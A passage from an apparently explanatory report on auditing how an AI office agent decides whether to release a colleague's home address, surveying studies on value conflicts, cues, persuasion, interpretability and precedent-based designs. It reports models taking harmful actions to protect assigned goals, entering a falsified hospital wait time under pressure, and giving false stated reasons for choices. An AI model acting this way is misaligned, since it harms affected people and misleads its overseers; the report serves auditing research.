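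But the runs probably aren't independent, because five samples of one wording resemble each other. In the extreme case where all five samples always agree, the 50 runs contain only as much information as ten. The standard error then rises to 0.21, which is larger than the gap. The agent would have released the address for seven wordings in one situation and five in the other, so the whole difference could come from two wordings.

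Real models may be close to this extreme. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested frontier models on 50 clinical dilemmas and found that they decided very consistently across repeated queries, even on cases that sharply divided physicians. An auditor with 50 runs would therefore usually learn more from 25 wordings sampled twice each than from ten sampled five times each. But the auditor should keep at least two samples per wording, since one can't show whether the agent answers the same wording consistently. Using matching wordings in both situations also helps, because the auditor can then compare them one by one.

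If no factor made any difference, about six of the 126 pairs would still differ by at least two standard errors by chance, and about three of those would be in the wrong direction. A few reversals therefore mean little unless they appear again in a fresh set of runs.

### What the agent says is right and what it does

Asking the agent about its priorities would take much less work, but the answers may not carry over to real conflicts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then 1,440 questions in which two values conflicted, such as security and independence. Another model scored how strongly each response expressed each value. In the conflicts, tradition and the welfare of people close by gained priority in all ten models, while concern for humanity in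 general lost priority in eight. The models' priorities also shifted predictably when the researchers assigned them a role on one side of the conflict. The office test should therefore give the agent its normal role and instructions.

Even a model's judgment about a case may not predict how it acts in that case. In *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a hospital administrator called Dana has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. The small open model OLMo-3 consistently chose the honest figure when asked which option was right for Dana, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when asked to act as Dana.

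The study used 248 such scenarios and ran each again with the pressure removed. In 19% of the scenarios where the pressure seemed to affect OLMo-3, the model mostly took the action it had judged wrong. This share fell to 10% without the pressure and rose to 58% when the operator ordered the wrong action. The difference between 19% and 10% is barely distinguishable from chance, but the pressure had a clearer effect, of about five percentage points, on the probabilities the model assigned to each option. The 19% is not a general rate, because Reblitz-Richardson had selected these scenarios using the model's actions.

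Across a larger set of 586 scenarios, pressure had an effect of two to three points on OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1, and no detectable effect on three other models. One of these, Tulu 3, starts from the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1 and differs only in its later training. A company therefore can't assume a test result still applies after it updates the model.

Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the actions of OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 closer to their own judgments. But when following a written approval rule would harm someone who was absent, this reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards the rule. An office agent that reasons first might likewise refuse an unverified caller during a real emergency.

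The form of the response also affects which action a model chooses. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested Qwen2.5-32B on 94 conflicts in which it could achieve its goal only by doing harm. It chose the harm 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% of the time when it had to issue a tool call. An auditor who only asks the office agent what it would do could badly underestimate how often it sends the address.

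In a simulated mailbox, where the model first had to find the relevant facts, the rate was only 3%. In 84% of the runs there was neither the harm nor a refusal, so refusals don't explain the low rate. Office runs can also end this way, for instance when the agent asks the personnel department for a welfare check. Suppose that in 50 runs the agent releases the address ten times, withholds it five times and does something else 35 times. It releases the address in 20% of all runs but in 67% of those where it either releases or withholds it. The auditor needs both figures, because a low release rate on its own could be mistaken for respect for privacy.

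### Reversing a cue

The auditor can also hold the factors fixed and vary something else, to find things that influence the agent but shouldn't. Averages can hide these influences. Suppose half the wordings mention that the director wants quick answers, and the other half mention that the director is worried about leaks. If the agent releases the address 80% of the time with the first remark and 20% with the second, its overall rate is 50%, and it seems merely undecided.

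Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, posed each choice in three ways: without a cue, with a cue towards one option, and with the same cue reversed. In one task a model had to choose which of two groups to save, and a cue might be that the user preferred one of them. They tested five model families, with and without reasoning, on three sets of dilemmas. The cues shifted choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, whereas repeating the runs without a cue changed them by one to three points.

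On two of the three sets, about 40% of the conditions that had looked neutral without a cue were easier to push one way than the other. After correction for multiple comparisons, the shares were 43% on one set and 29% on the other. Similarly, an agent's release rate could rise from 50% to 80% when the director wants speed but fall only to 45% when the director wants caution. Testing with only one cue would miss this difference.

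Some cues had the opposite effect to the one intended. These backfires made up 18% and 11% of the significant effects on the same two sets, and almost none of those on the third. When the researchers asked the models about a sample of backfires, 78% of the responses identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. This varied by model, and DeepSeek's responses usually acknowledged that the cue had pushed it the other way. But an auditor evidently can't find out by asking a model whether a cue affected its choice.

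Turning on reasoning generally did not increase the effect of social pressure, such as a user's preference, and it considerably reduced that effect on the task of choosing whom to save. But it more than tripled the effect of showing the model three example decisions. The reasoning traces suggest that models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. A company that shows its agent past decisions should therefore also test it with a reversed set of examples.

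For the office, the auditor could test each of the 16 settled situations with an added cue and with its reverse. At 50 runs per version, this takes another 1,600 runs. Adding either one doesn't change the factors, so the precedents still require the same outcomes.

### Stronger and weaker advocates

A requester's arguments are harder to classify than the director's remarks, because a good argument may contain a real reason. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, first released in April 2026) examined how much the quality of the advocate affects models that decide legal cases. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups decided between arguments from two different advocates. Each advocate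 argued a randomly chosen side, so a judge unaffected by the advocates would have let each win half the time.

The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, which was usually far more than the variation when the judges decided without arguments.

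Some persuasion is desirable. As Suttle and Lillis point out, a judge who can't be persuaded doesn't give the parties a fair hearing. A low persuadability score can also be misleading. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge, but its decisions changed 58% of the time when the order was reversed. When it heard only the argument against its initial view, it switched sides in 82% of trials. Its low score seems to reflect difficulty telling strong arguments from weak ones rather than independent judgement.

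The auditor could write a clumsy and an eloquent version of each request, keeping the factors the same, and also vary the order of the factors. Neither change should affect the outcome in a settled situation. In an open one, eloquence might reasonably have some influence, but order should not. If the eloquent version mentions a new fact, such as a history of fainting, the auditor should add a factor for it or remove it from the test.

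### Weights or a priority ordering

The ordering isn't the only way to predict an agent's choices. Researchers can also fit a numerical model to its behaviour. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used one that psychologists had developed for polite speech. Imagine that a friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five. The speaker can choose from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The model gives each phrase a total value:

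> total value = (weight × information) + (weight × kindness) + (weight × impression)

The last term is how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Phrases with a higher total are more likely, and the researchers look for the weights that best explain the observed choices. On responses held back from the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. Random weights are easy to beat, but the fitted weights also shifted sensibly when a prompt told the language models to make someone feel good. The weight on information fell and the weight on impression rose. However, the researchers choose the three goals in advance, so the fit can't reveal a fourth.

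For the office agent, a simple version adds the weights of the factors for release and subtracts the weights of the factors for withholding. The total is the log-odds of release, so a total of 0 means a 50% chance of release. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for r1, 0.5 for w1, 1 for w2 and 2.5 for w3 (unverified).

| Situation | Total | Predicted release rate | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 against w1 | 1.5 | 82% | Release |
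| r1 against w1 and w2 | 0.5 | 62% | Release |
| r1 against w3 | −0.5 | 38% | Withhold |

Weights fit better than an ordering when the agent responds by degrees, as it does here, and when several weak factors add up. In the second row, both methods predict most decisions correctly, but the weights also predict that about 19 of 50 runs will go the other way. Those runs still contradict precedent 1, so being able to predict them doesn't make them acceptable.

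An ordering fits better when one factor settles the matter whatever else is present. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes an extreme version called Take The Best, which chooses between two options using only the most reliable feature on which they differ. With a weighted sum, enough small advantages can always make up for a large disadvantage. Some people regard certain values as inviolable and object even to discussing a tradeoff, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes in describing work by Philip Tetlock. An auditor could imitate such a value with a huge weight, but the model would still imply that enough minor conveniences justify telling a stalker where someone lives.

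Some consistent patterns of decisions also can't be reproduced by any set of weights. Suppose the agent releases an address for r1 against w2 and for r2 (job needs it) against w3, but withholds it for r1 against w3 and for r2 against w2. These decisions are consistent under the reason model. But for a weighted sum to produce both releases, r1 and r2 together must outweigh w2 and w3 together, and for it to produce both refusals, r1 and r2 together must not outweigh them. Adding a general lean towards release or withholding doesn't help, because it affects the releases and the refusals equally.

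Jaipersaud and Creager had Qwen2.5-32B compare 14 goals with one another, and separately 18 harms, to estimate how much each mattered to it. Adding the goal and harm estimates explained 56% of the variation in the model's preferences across conflicts held back from the fitting. When they instead fitted a separate effect for each goal and harm directly to the conflicts, this rose to 81%. The model's general views about what mattered therefore only partly predicted how it treated particular goals and harms when they conflicted.

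The auditor can fit weights to 40 of the 49 situations and see how well they predict the other nine, then repeat this with different situations held back. The auditor should hold back whole situations rather than individual runs, because otherwise the weights will already have been fitted to requests nearly identical to the test ones.

### How to read a failed prediction

Prediction can fail for several reasons, and the pattern of failures helps to tell them apart.

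| Cause | Repeated samples of one wording | Where predictions fail | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing factor | Agree | In wordings that share some unlisted fact | Add or remove that fact |
| Labelling error | Agree | Wherever the prediction relied on the wrong label | Reread the original request |
| Unstable agent | Disagree | In many unrelated situations, and in different ones on a rerun | Repeat the runs |
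| False stated reason | Agree | Where the stated reason is present but another factor is absent | Remove each factor in turn |

A missing factor can make an agent look undecided. Suppose that in six of the ten wordings the team leader mentions a recent argument with the colleague. The agent withholds the address in all 30 of those runs and releases it in the other 20. The overall release rate of 40% suggests a close tradeoff, but the rate for each wording is either 0% or 100%. The auditor should check the rate for each wording before concluding that an agent is undecided.

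If the cause is **a labelling error**, the agent may have behaved consistently. For example, if a labeller wrongly recorded safety as present in precedent 1, the predictions that rely on this precedent may fail while those from precedent 2 hold. Correcting the record changes the predictions, and the auditor can check the new ones against the existing runs. The error may also be in the test, if its wording was meant to suggest danger but most readers would see none.

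An unstable agent has no priorities for the auditor to recover. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and Shiller (2025) offered eight models tradeoffs about their own operation, such as accepting less computing power or being shut down. Of 48 combinations of model and type of tradeoff, 26 showed no detectable tradeoff and only five showed a coherent preference. These were unusual choices for a model to face, and the models are now old, so an office agent may well be more stable. But if its sampled answers disagree throughout, the company should deal with that instability before debating whether privacy outweighs safety.

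If **the stated reason is false**, the agent's behaviour is still consistent but depends on a different factor. Suppose the agent releases the address in 96% of runs with precedent 1's factors. Removing r1 (safety) lowers the rate only to 90%, but removing r2 (the requester's job) lowers it to 10%. The agent named safety as its reason, but its decision depended mostly on the requester's job.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that the priorities language models state quite often differ from those their choices imply. They had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy and safety, and name the attribute that mattered most. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute a model named was the most influential according to these weights only 61% of the time.

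These mismatches between the attribute the model named and the one the fitted weights identified were more common in close calls. They occurred in 42% of cases when the two most influential attributes were nearly equal, but in only 11% when one clearly dominated. To test which attribute affected the choice more, the researchers took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the one the weights identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The weights were the better guide, but the stated reasons were often relevant too.

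Asking for more detail may not solve the problem. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to make choices, such as which flat to buy, using randomly selected weights, and then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights fitted to the models' choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training may also have stored facts about these preferences, so even an accurate answer could come from memory rather than from observing the decision. An auditor can use such an answer to choose which factor to remove first, but should still remove the others.

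## Looking for the factors inside the model

When an auditor changes a fact in a request, the wording changes too, so it can be hard to tell which change the agent responded to. With access to the model, the auditor can leave the request alone and look for the factors in the numbers the model computes while processing it. Researchers call this kind of work interpretability.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

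A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

A linear probe is a small, separate classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To look for w3 (unverified requester), an auditor would train a probe on requests with and without that factor, leaving the model unchanged, and test it on new ones. If the probe works, the activations contain information that correlates with the factor.

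A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few features. Each feature is a direction, with a strength for each token that is usually zero. One autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which 100 are active at a time. Nobody decides in advance what the features represent, so researchers usually read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and then suggest a label.

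An expert catalogue's definitions existed before anyone examined the model, so a search for its factors can fail. A label invented to fit a feature is hard to prove wrong. The catalogue also supplies distinctions to test. For example, CATO, the trade secret system with 26 factors, distinguishes information that someone could learn by reverse-engineering a product from information that the defendant did learn that way. The same definitions also apply to every model, whereas a feature's number identifies it only within its own autoencoder.

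### Twenty-six factors in three models

Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley, a co-developer of HYPO, carried out such a search in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026). They wanted texts with one factor at a time, which real cases rarely provide, so they had a language model write passages of two to four sentences. A second model labelled each passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. A blind human check of 220 passages confirmed 217 of the labels.

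The three open models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Ashley measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random passage with the factor than to a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Probes that used all the activations reached at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. These figures are slightly inflated, because they come from whichever of three layers did best on the test passages.

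For the autoencoders, the researchers used training passages to pick the features that best separated each factor. The table shows the average AUC across the 26 factors at the middle layer they tested.

| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random ones | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

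An AUC of 0.95 is impressive for a single feature but may be too low for an audit. A classifier at that level might catch 88% of the requests that contain a factor and wrongly flag 12% of those that don't. If only one request in twenty contains the factor, about 72% of the flags would be false.

A more basic problem is that a classifier using only words and pairs of neighbouring words, with no access to any model, also came close to perfect. This is possible because some passages share wording. For example, two of the published passages about a plaintiff who took no security measures contain the same sentence about a shared drive without access controls. As Zhang and Ashley acknowledge, the probes may therefore have detected typical phrases rather than the legal fact.

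Related factors also sometimes shared a feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best feature for "could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "was reverse-engineered". In each of the other two models, one feature was best for both information available from public sources and disclosure in a public forum. If an office agent's model had one feature for both w1 (sensitive) and w2 (asked for privacy), an auditor couldn't tell from that feature which factor the agent had detected.

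### Testing for wording

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether features respond to wording and applied it to features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. When they inserted a few words associated with a feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, depending on the set-up. They examined 248 of the remaining features more closely, using a language model to write ordinary texts designed to activate each feature and to paraphrase real reasoning so as to avoid activating it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature, though the standard is strict, and Ma and colleagues note that a model could spread its reasoning over many features.

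An auditor could apply both tests to a feature for w2. The feature should stay inactive if someone writes "please keep this private" about a surprise party, and it should become active if a colleague writes that she would rather people at work didn't know where she lives.

### Information the model doesn't use

Even a feature that tracks the right fact may have no effect on the decision. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B, after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. It compared a list of the features most closely aligned with a truth probe with a list of the features the model's answer was most sensitive to. The two lists shared only about 12% of their entries.

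They then removed features with a simple subtraction:

> new activations = old activations − (feature's strength × feature's direction)

Removing features that were on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In repeats with other samples, removing features on both lists changed only 10.5% of answers on average, but the three kinds of removal ranked in the same order. The model kept giving valid true-or-false answers, so the changes weren't a sign of general damage.

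Zhang and Ashley did not try removing or strengthening any of the features they found, but they suggest this as future work. Until someone does it, nobody knows which of these features affect a model's answers.

### Steering moral reasoning

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, March 2026) combined probes and steering in two models with about 70 billion parameters each. The models reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The framework with the most points changed in more than half of the transitions from one step to the next.

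Compared with a baseline that always predicted the training average, probes predicted how the points would be divided with 22.6% less error for Llama-3.3-70B and 13.8% less for Qwen2.5-72B. To steer the models, Huang and colleagues took the difference between average activations in reasoning that kept to one framework and reasoning that kept switching. Adding this difference to the models' activations reduced switching by 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen at the best of many layers. Across the early layers, the average reduction was only 0.8% in Llama and 3.1% in Qwen.

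This fills little of the gap that Zhang and Ashley left, because the direction separates steady from unsteady reasoning, not one consideration from another, and the study measured switching and accuracy rather than which value determined the answer. Less switching isn't clearly an improvement. In a separate test, six OpenAI models reasoning in steps were right 60.8% of the time when free to mix frameworks and 53.4% when confined to one. The most useful finding for an auditor may be that the best layers for reading a signal aren't always the best for changing it. The probes worked best at layers 63 and 17, while steering worked best at layers 6 and 1.

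*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using directions for particular moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Steering the models along these directions predictably shifted their judgments about the matching concern.

### Steering conflicts between values

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) is the most relevant later study. Che and Wu wrote requests in which two of ten values conflicted, and another model scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each value. They used the answering model's activations to place every value on a shared axis. The positions of two values show which way to push the model to favour one over the other, even if that pair was left out when fitting the axis.

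Steering moved the answers the intended way on all eight pairs tested in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one way rather than the other changed the difference between the two scores by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions. For privacy against autonomy, a direction fitted to that pair changed the difference by 85.7 points.

This is good evidence that a change inside a model can alter which value wins. But the directions were not very specific to the value pairs they were fitted to. A direction fitted to one pair still moved the answers on a different pair by more than ten points in 86% of 90 comparisons. Che and Wu think the shared axis mainly captures a broad contrast between protective values and helpfulness or autonomy. The office agent has to weigh safety against privacy, which are both protective. The shared axis predicted outcomes less well for such pairs, and the steering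 tests did not include harmlessness against privacy. Che and Wu also say further tests are needed to identify the mechanism the model itself uses.

Changing one internal signal at a time can make a model's behaviour worse. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) identified directions inside models for the type of information, the recipient, and the terms on which someone shared it. Probes detected privacy violations almost perfectly, yet Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 42.5% of role-plays. On a separate benchmark, it leaked in 24.1% of scenarios without steering. Steering along any one of the three directions raised that 24.1% to between 53% and 63%, while steering along all three reduced it to 2.6%.

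However, the same three-way steering reduced the model's helpfulness on unrelated instructions from 4.58 to 1.04 out of 5. The steered model may have kept secrets mainly because it could hardly write a useful answer.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies suppresses the signal for one factor and checks whether the decision changes as a priority ordering implies it should. An auditor could try this on an office agent if the company provides access to the model's activations.

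Suppose an unverified account reports that a colleague has gone silent and asks for her home address. The request contains r1 (safety), w1 and w3, and precedent 2 requires the agent to withhold the address. The auditor keeps the wording of the request fixed and suppresses one signal at a time.

| Suppressed signal | What should remain | Predicted decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | r1 against w1 and w3 | Withhold |
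| w3 (unverified) | r1 against w1 | Release |
| w1 (sensitive) | r1 against w3 | Withhold |
| A random direction of equal size | r1 against w1 and w3 | Withhold |

Only suppressing w3 should reverse the decision, because precedent 1 then requires release. The same reversal should occur if w2 replaces w1 or appears alongside it. The auditor can also run the test backwards by adding the w3 signal to a request from a verified team leader, which should make the agent withhold the address. If the agent releases addresses more often no matter which signal the auditor suppresses, the intervention is probably just disrupting the agent.

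In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), the researchers could not use a probe's direction to change the model, so they used the difference between average activations instead. Even that lost its specific effect when they applied it too strongly. The auditor should therefore choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of requests and run the experiment on another.

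The auditor must also check that the suppression works at all. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which steering should have changed a model's answers but changed none of 400, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that method. In the office example, the auditor could ask the agent whether the requester is verified. With w3 suppressed, the agent should no longer answer that the account is unverified, but it should still answer correctly that the colleague is silent and that home addresses are sensitive. If the agent writes a reasoning trace, the suppression has to continue while it writes. Otherwise it may write early on that the account is unverified and later read this back from its own text.

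Damage is a particular concern with agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), skipping one part of a layer changed the agent's action in up to 29.2% of cases, although the researchers had not aimed at any particular action. Steering along a direction associated with the action did no better than steering along a random one. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives one reason why it is difficult to remove a signal without causing damage. In a medical model, 88% of the signal the researchers wanted to correct overlapped with activity the model needed for its task, and erasing the signal reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The auditor should therefore also run the altered agent on ordinary office tasks.

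If the decisions match the table and the agent still works normally, the auditor has good evidence that w3 was a real reason for withholding the address. If the agent still withholds the address with w3 suppressed, its stated reason may be false, or the model may hold the same information in a second place. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by sending the same request from a verified account. If the agent still withholds the address, it was probably not relying on w3. If it now releases the address, it does respond to verification, but through a signal that the auditor has not yet found.

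## Letting precedents or argument graphs take part in the decision

Even an auditor with full access to a model's activations may not find out why it released an address. A company can instead move part of the decision out of the model and into something people can inspect, such as a case base or an argument graph. A hybrid design divides the work between a language model and a formal model of cases or arguments. The office agent could use any of four hybrid designs.

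| Design | What happens when someone asks for an address | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents in the prompt | The agent reads similar past cases before answering | The language model |
| Formal decision | The model labels factors or scores arguments, and a fixed rule calculates the outcome | The rule, using the model's inputs |
| Formal check | The model decides, and a program tests the decision against precedents or written rules | The model, unless the program rejects its decision |
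| Inspectable score | Before deployment, the company trains the agent on a score made up of separate, weighted criteria | The trained model |

### Showing precedents to the model

Putting precedents in the prompt takes the least work, because the company only has to search its records and paste in the results. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how precedents in the prompt affect decisions on refunds, insurance claims and similar requests. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, and wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. They ran each request through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times and kept the 65 that it approved at least once and denied at least once.

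For each request, the researchers wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. Under the policy, three should be approved and three denied. The model then saw one set of three as past cases before deciding the request. The researchers could present these cases as approved, as denied, or with no outcome, without changing the facts.

One customer requested a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update had removed the advertised co-op mode. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to Steam's discretion. The near-copies that called for denial were weaker requests, from a customer with a cheating ban, one who wanted a refund for in-game currency, and one who had played for 120 hours. When the records showed that Steam had denied these requests, DeepSeek denied the new one in all six runs.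 When the records showed approvals, it approved the new one in all six, citing "similar past cases" in one explanation.

Across the 65 requests, switching the three recorded outcomes from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. But when the outcomes were hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often after seeing cases whose facts called for approval than after seeing cases whose facts called for denial.

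### Why this is not following precedent

Only the result model of precedent applies to this experiment, because the records contain no stated reasons. Suppose, as in the Steam example, that the near-copies calling for approval are stronger than the request and those calling for denial are weaker. Under the result model, approvals of the weaker cases then force approval of the request, denials of the stronger ones force denial, and other combinations leave the request open. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the request, with the result model's prediction in brackets. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved it 55.1% of the time.

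| Recorded outcome | Precedents with stronger facts | Precedents with weaker facts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% (open) | 73.6% (approval forced) |
| Hidden | 33.1% (open) | 59.2% (open) |
| Denied | 5.6% (denial forced) | 28.7% (open) |

In both forced combinations, DeepSeek's decisions shifted toward the outcome the precedents required, but it still contradicted the precedents in 26.4% of decisions where they required approval. It was instructed to apply the written policy, though, and was not told that the precedents were binding.

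The open combinations are a bigger problem for an auditor. A case without an outcome is not a precedent, so the facts of past cases should make no difference when their outcomes are hidden. Accurate records should also leave the request open, because the company can approve a strong request and deny a weak one without committing itself to either decision on a request in between. Yet accurate records of approvals reduced the approval rate from 55.1% to 44.1%, and accurate records of denials reduced it to 28.7%.

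Stronger past cases clearly counted against requests that people would have approved, as well as ones they would have denied. This suggests that the past cases didn't only help the model notice real weaknesses, such as three hours of play when three earlier customers had played for less than two. Three annotators judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy. They also judged 20 of the near-copies and agreed with the researchers' labels on all of them. If stronger past cases only corrected the model's mistakes, they should mainly lower approval of requests that the annotators would deny. But they lowered approval by 24.6 points for the 19 requests that the annotators approved and by 23.3 points for the 20 they denied; the policy didn't settle the remaining one. The groups are too small to compare the two drops precisely.

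Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiments cannot separate. The model may be responding to features that the request lacks compared with the past cases, whether or not the policy makes those features decisive. Or strong cases may raise the model's standard for approval in general.

When the precedents were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their outcomes moved approval by only 9.0 points, about a fifth of the 42.7 points that near-copies of the request itself produced in the same experiment. The facts kept about three quarters of their effect. Some of the drop may be appropriate, since a case about a different request can depend on a different rule. But the office agent would probably see many near-copies of the request it is deciding, because the same few kinds of request recur.

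It is uncertain whether clear requests are less vulnerable. On requests that DeepSeek always denied without precedents, switching the outcomes of another request's near-copies had no detectable effect. A test with 24 requests that one step of arithmetic could settle was inconclusive. Without precedents, GPT-5.6 Luna decided 45 of the 65 main requests the same way in all six tries, but switching the outcomes of their own near-copies still moved its approval rate by 27.2 points. In a separate test with fictional policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of the outcomes from 55.1 to 37.5 points. This may be partly because reasoning also made the model much stricter in general.

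An auditor could repeat this experiment on the office agent by running each close request in three versions, with the retrieved outcomes shown as recorded, reversed, or hidden. If the decision changes between the recorded and hidden versions, the outcomes caused the change, and the auditor can check whether a precedent justified it. The agent's explanation is unlikely to help, because the explanation in the Steam example cited a real policy provision and real past cases but still depended on three altered lines.

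### Re-checking the recorded outcomes

If recorded outcomes have this much influence, a wrong record can lead to more wrong decisions. Yao and colleagues tried a safeguard in which a model decides each retrieved case again from its facts, and the prompt shows this new outcome instead of the stored one. They tested it on a store of 468 past cases after randomly reversing a quarter of the outcomes.

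Without the safeguard, wrong stored outcomes shifted decisions on new requests by 15.7 points. The goal was to cut this shift by at least 70%. The four versions of the safeguard cut it by an estimated 31% to 50%, and these reductions were not clearly different from zero. The remaining shift came from the checking models' own mistakes, since these models never saw the stored outcomes.

A further analysis counted only shifts towards the reversed outcomes. Unchecked records shifted decisions by 18.3 points when the errors were random, and by 40.2 points when they were in the cases that the search was most likely to retrieve. With re-checking, the shift was between −2.0 and 9.8 points. Re-checking removed most of the harm from bad records but introduced some new errors. Hiding the outcomes worked about as well against random errors, but less well when the errors were in the cases most likely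 to be retrieved.

Re-checking has another drawback for a case base that people have reviewed. Suppose a reviewer ruled that a request for privacy should prevail, although the agent's model would have released the address. Re-checking would replace the ruling with the same model preference that the reviewer meant to correct. The office would do better to use re-checking only to flag records for a person to look at.

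### Letting a rule calculate the answer

A program that applies the result model or the reason model would avoid these problems because it ignores cases without outcomes and treats near-copies like any other precedent. But it gives no answer when the precedents leave a request open. The company could use an argument graph to decide those requests.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested this on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates. The questions included whether a party won before the US Supreme Court, whether a reply changed someone's mind online, and how Wikipedia editors settled a proposal to delete an article. The researchers removed any text that gave away the result.

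| Method | Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | A rule applied to arguments that a model wrote and scored | 64.6–65.7% |
| Direct answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4% |
| Decision model alone | Perplexity Decider, which returns a score for each possible answer | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg | A rule applied to a graph designed for debates | 78.3–78.4% |

An ArgLLM was about nine points less accurate than asking a model directly. Qnt-Arg, the researchers' own method, did better than both. It writes arguments from the perspective of each speaker in the debate, and scores each argument separately from how strongly it bears on the claim. It also starts the claim at the score the decision model gave after reading the whole debate, whereas the ArgLLM started every claim at a neutral 0.5.

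Much of Qnt-Arg's accuracy comes from its starting score. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, barely above the direct answer, with a neutral starting score, and to 75.3% with DeepSeek's own score. The whole graph added 1.4 points to the accuracy of the decision model alone, or about 31 more correct answers out of 2,186. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones, so it helped mainly when the model was less confident.

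Some of the improvement over the ArgLLM does come from the arguments. With a neutral start and the ArgLLM's simpler scoring, Qnt-Arg still reached 72.4%, compared with 64.6% for an ArgLLM of the same depth. Basing arguments on what the speakers said seems to have helped. But these questions are about who won a debate, and the side with worse arguments can win. The results therefore don't show that using a graph would lead to better value tradeoffs.

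#### A starting score can decide the case

The office example shows how much a starting score can hide. In the earlier graph, the argument for release scored 0.8, and the opposing arguments combined to 0.7, or to 0.85 if the requester was unverified. If *s* is the starting score for releasing the address, the rule gives:

- **Verified requester:** final score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1
- **Unverified requester:** final score = *s* − *s* × 0.05

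As before, the agent releases the address if the final score is above 0.5. Precedent 1 requires release to the verified requester, so the starting score must be above about 0.444. Precedent 2 requires the agent to withhold the address from the unverified requester, so the starting score must be no higher than about 0.526. The neutral starting score of 0.5 satisfies both.

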